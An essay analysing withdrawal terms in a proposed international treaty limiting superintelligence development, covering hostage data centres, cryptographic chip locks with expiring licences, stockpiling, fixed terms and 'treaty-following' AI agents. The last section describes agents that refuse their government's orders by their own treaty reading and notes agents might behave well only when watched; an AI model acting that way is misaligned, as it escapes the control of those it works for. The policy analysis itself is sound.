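The MIRI draft affirms that each member may withdraw "in exercising its national sovereignty". A state that withdraws no longer has to accept inspections or police its researchers. But it loses its large computing clusters, and the other members may still attack it if they have credible evidence that it is pursuing superintelligence. This leaves it worse off than a state that never joined, which can keep the chips it already has. A government that thinks it might want to leave later therefore has some reason not to join.

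The terms are hardest on the two states the treaty needs most. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a million would have cost about $31 billion. Supervision of the chips' removal would probably be harder to accept than the cost. If the United States withdrew while it and China were the council's only members, Chinese officials could help oversee the removal of American chips while China kept its own. The withdrawal article does not say whether a departing council member would still have a veto over where its chips went. An American president seems very unlikely to withdraw on these terms. A leading AI state would more likely stay, renegotiate or break the treaty.

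Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their terms go beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties. They argue that if one country withdrew to race for superintelligence, others might follow, so the agreement needs barriers to withdrawal. The certification is also meant to protect the departing country, because members that have seen it give up its chips have less reason to attack it. A departing country that wants different terms can negotiate them separately. Scher and colleagues describe their clause as minimal deterrence and list harsher measures that members could add.

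This is a good defence of the barriers for anyone who shares their view of superintelligence, but a weaker defence of calling what remains a right to leave. A member can stop taking part, which a small state with few chips might still value, but it cannot get back the freedom it had before joining. Members could make the right more useful by paying the departing state for the chips they took (about $3 billion for the state in the timeline) and by giving its hospitals and schools supervised access to existing models.

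### Data centres in other countries

One of the harsher measures is to put members' main AI data centres in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy them if the owner left the agreement. If the state in the timeline kept three-quarters of its chips abroad and lost them, its three-month run would take almost a year.

The technology is ordinary, since companies already run data centres far from their customers. The arrangement would also need inspectors in the owner's own territory, because a hidden stock of chips at home would defeat it. A copy of a model's weights might defeat it too, because the owner could bring the copy home and train it further. A powerful owner could also threaten the host or send troops to seize the site. The host might keep the chips for itself, or side with one member against another.

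The United States already accepts a good deal of AI infrastructure abroad. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* reports that critics think the deals hand critical infrastructure "to the highest bidder". Supporters think the deals tie Abu Dhabi and Riyadh to American technology, and expect the data centres to give Washington influence over the host countries. Hostage data centres would instead give the host countries influence over Washington. A government that expected AI to decide its security would probably offer only some of its civilian capacity.

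### Shared shutdown controls

Members could instead leave the chips where they are and share the power to turn them off. Scher and colleagues mention two versions. In one, American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's clusters, so that either country could permanently shut down the other's. In the other, manufacturers could build new chips that work only while several members keep approving them.

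The hardware report describes how the second version could work. Each AI chip would have a security processor that accepts new operating rules only if all the approving states have signed them with cryptographic keys. The rules would expire after a set time, such as three months, and the chip would then lock unless enough of the approving states, perhaps a majority, had extended them. A protective enclosure would guard the processor. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) specifies that the enclosure should permanently disable the chip before an attacker can get round the controls.

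The expiry time determines how much computing a state could do before its chips locked. A state that started the 87-day run just after a three-month renewal could finish it. With monthly renewals, it would get about a third of the way. The chips could also block any run above the limit, which would prevent a state from starting one. Limits on the amount of computation are fairly easy to write as rules for a chip, but it may be impossible to write rules that identify every dangerous use.

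Licences would also help with chips that a state claimed to have lost. A government planning to leave might report a shipment missing and move it to a secret site. If the other members could refuse to renew the licences for just those chips, the chips would soon be useless.

A state that makes its own chips could still escape by producing unlocked ones, but this would happen gradually, giving the others time to react. A worse danger is that one state secretly finds a way round the locks on its own chips and then refuses to sign any new rules, leaving everyone else restricted. The hardware report acknowledges that this possibility alone could make shared locks unacceptable to many key states. Members could also abuse the controls. For example, if three states decided on extensions by majority vote, any two could threaten to shut down the third's chips.

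The report therefore leans towards hardware that only proves what the chips are doing and gives no state power over another state's chips. Any member could then break out overnight, but the others could respond as soon as they noticed. In the two-bloc model, this keeps the first leaver's chance of winning closer to 50%. Such hardware would be the wrong choice only if a very short head start, perhaps a few hours, could be decisive.

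None of this hardware is ready for such a role. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) expects that early versions may have to compromise on security. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, proposes chips that need periodic authorisation, mainly to make smuggled chips less useful. It does not claim that these controls would be perfectly secure.

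American law does not yet require even a simpler feature, location tracking. Telling Washington where a chip is would be a much smaller step than letting Beijing turn it off. In November 2026 Congress was still considering the Chip Security Act, which would require tracking. The chip industry's trade association had called the bill's tracking rules "potentially infeasible", but a congressman who co-sponsored the bill said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could comply, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

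Distrust of China would be another obstacle. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank (NIPP 2026), argues that China wants arms control for AI because it intends to cheat while American companies obey the law. Locks would partly answer that objection because they don't depend on Chinese courts. But anyone who expects China to cheat will also expect its engineers to attack the locks. A leading AI state might be more willing to accept locks if they applied only to research chips, and chips in hospitals and power grids could always run approved models. The hardware report considers a similar fallback but says it would be very hard to build at first.

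### Losing the benefits of membership

Cutting off benefits to a state that leaves needs little new technology. But any chips the state already had would keep working for much longer than a three-month training run. Losing the benefits would most hurt a state that rented its computing power and had no chips of its own.

A state planning to leave could stockpile chips before giving notice, so that losing its supply would hurt less. Chinese firms placed orders early to build up stocks before American export controls took effect, according to Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*. The treaty would therefore need to cap each member's stock or provide for monitoring of unusual orders. Members could also suspend chip deliveries on the day a state gives notice, but that state would then have less reason to respect the notice period, because it would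 have lost its benefits while its duties continued for another year.

A leading AI state would probably accept this device more readily than the others, because it has the least to lose from it. The United States cannot be cut off from its own models, and China depends less on outside suppliers each year.

### Fixed terms

An agreement could also bind its members for a set time and then lapse unless they renewed it. Finke proposes five years, with a possible two-year extension. A fixed term needs no technology, and members know from the start when it ends. Without a withdrawal clause, a government that disliked the limits could wait for them to expire instead of breaking them.

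The weakness of an expiry date is that everyone can prepare for it. AI developers who expected the limits to lapse could buy chips and build data centres in the final year, then start training the day the limits ended. Finke notes that the members might have to restrict such preparations too, which would make the agreement harder to enforce. Anyone with an interest in the outcome could also time their lobbying to the expiry date.

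Any member whose consent is required can block renewal. New START had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years, which the United States and Russia agreed only shortly before the treaty would have expired. An AI agreement could require members to decide on renewal at least a year before it expires. If they didn't renew it, they would then have as long to negotiate as the slowest data centre in the timeline takes to build. The agreement could also keep its limits in force unless a set majority voted to end them.

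Leading AI states have often accepted arms control agreements that expire on a set date, and would probably accept one for AI. Their rivals may be less willing. Expiry frees every member on the same day, so no state gains by leaving first, but the state with the most chips starts with an advantage in the AI race that follows.

### AI agents that follow treaties

If AI agents come to do much of a government's work, they could make a secret exit harder. The legal article *Treaty-Following AI* proposes agents that follow their government's instructions unless doing so would violate a particular treaty. Before acting, an agent would look for treaty provisions that might apply, reason through their possible meanings and estimate the risk of a breach. It would refuse if the risk exceeded an agreed level. A government that wanted such agents to help with a forbidden training run would first have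 to leave the treaty openly.

The agents would have to be good at law and honest about their reasoning, and they are better at law. Researchers anonymously entered AI-generated written arguments in a 2025 international law competition, where they earned average to superior scores, although judges found their substantive analysis weak. In other experiments, models correctly described the method for identifying customary international law but had not used it to reach their answers. An agent might also favour readings that suited its government, or follow the treaty only when it believed someone was watching. *Treaty-Following AI* itself describes current agents as too brittle for the job.

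A government could defeat the scheme by using other agents. Members would have to verify which models each of them was running in ministries, military networks and data centres, and check that those models still followed the treaty. A leading AI state might agree to this for agents that manage trade or civilian research. Its armed forces would be much less willing to rely on systems that could refuse an order because of their own reading of a treaty.

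The article leaves open how such treaties should handle withdrawal. A lawful exit seems simple, since the agents could treat the obligations as over once the notice period had ended. A disputed exit, like North Korea's from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would be much harder, because the agents would have to decide whether their own government was still bound. If they decided that it was, they would refuse to work for a government that believed it had left.
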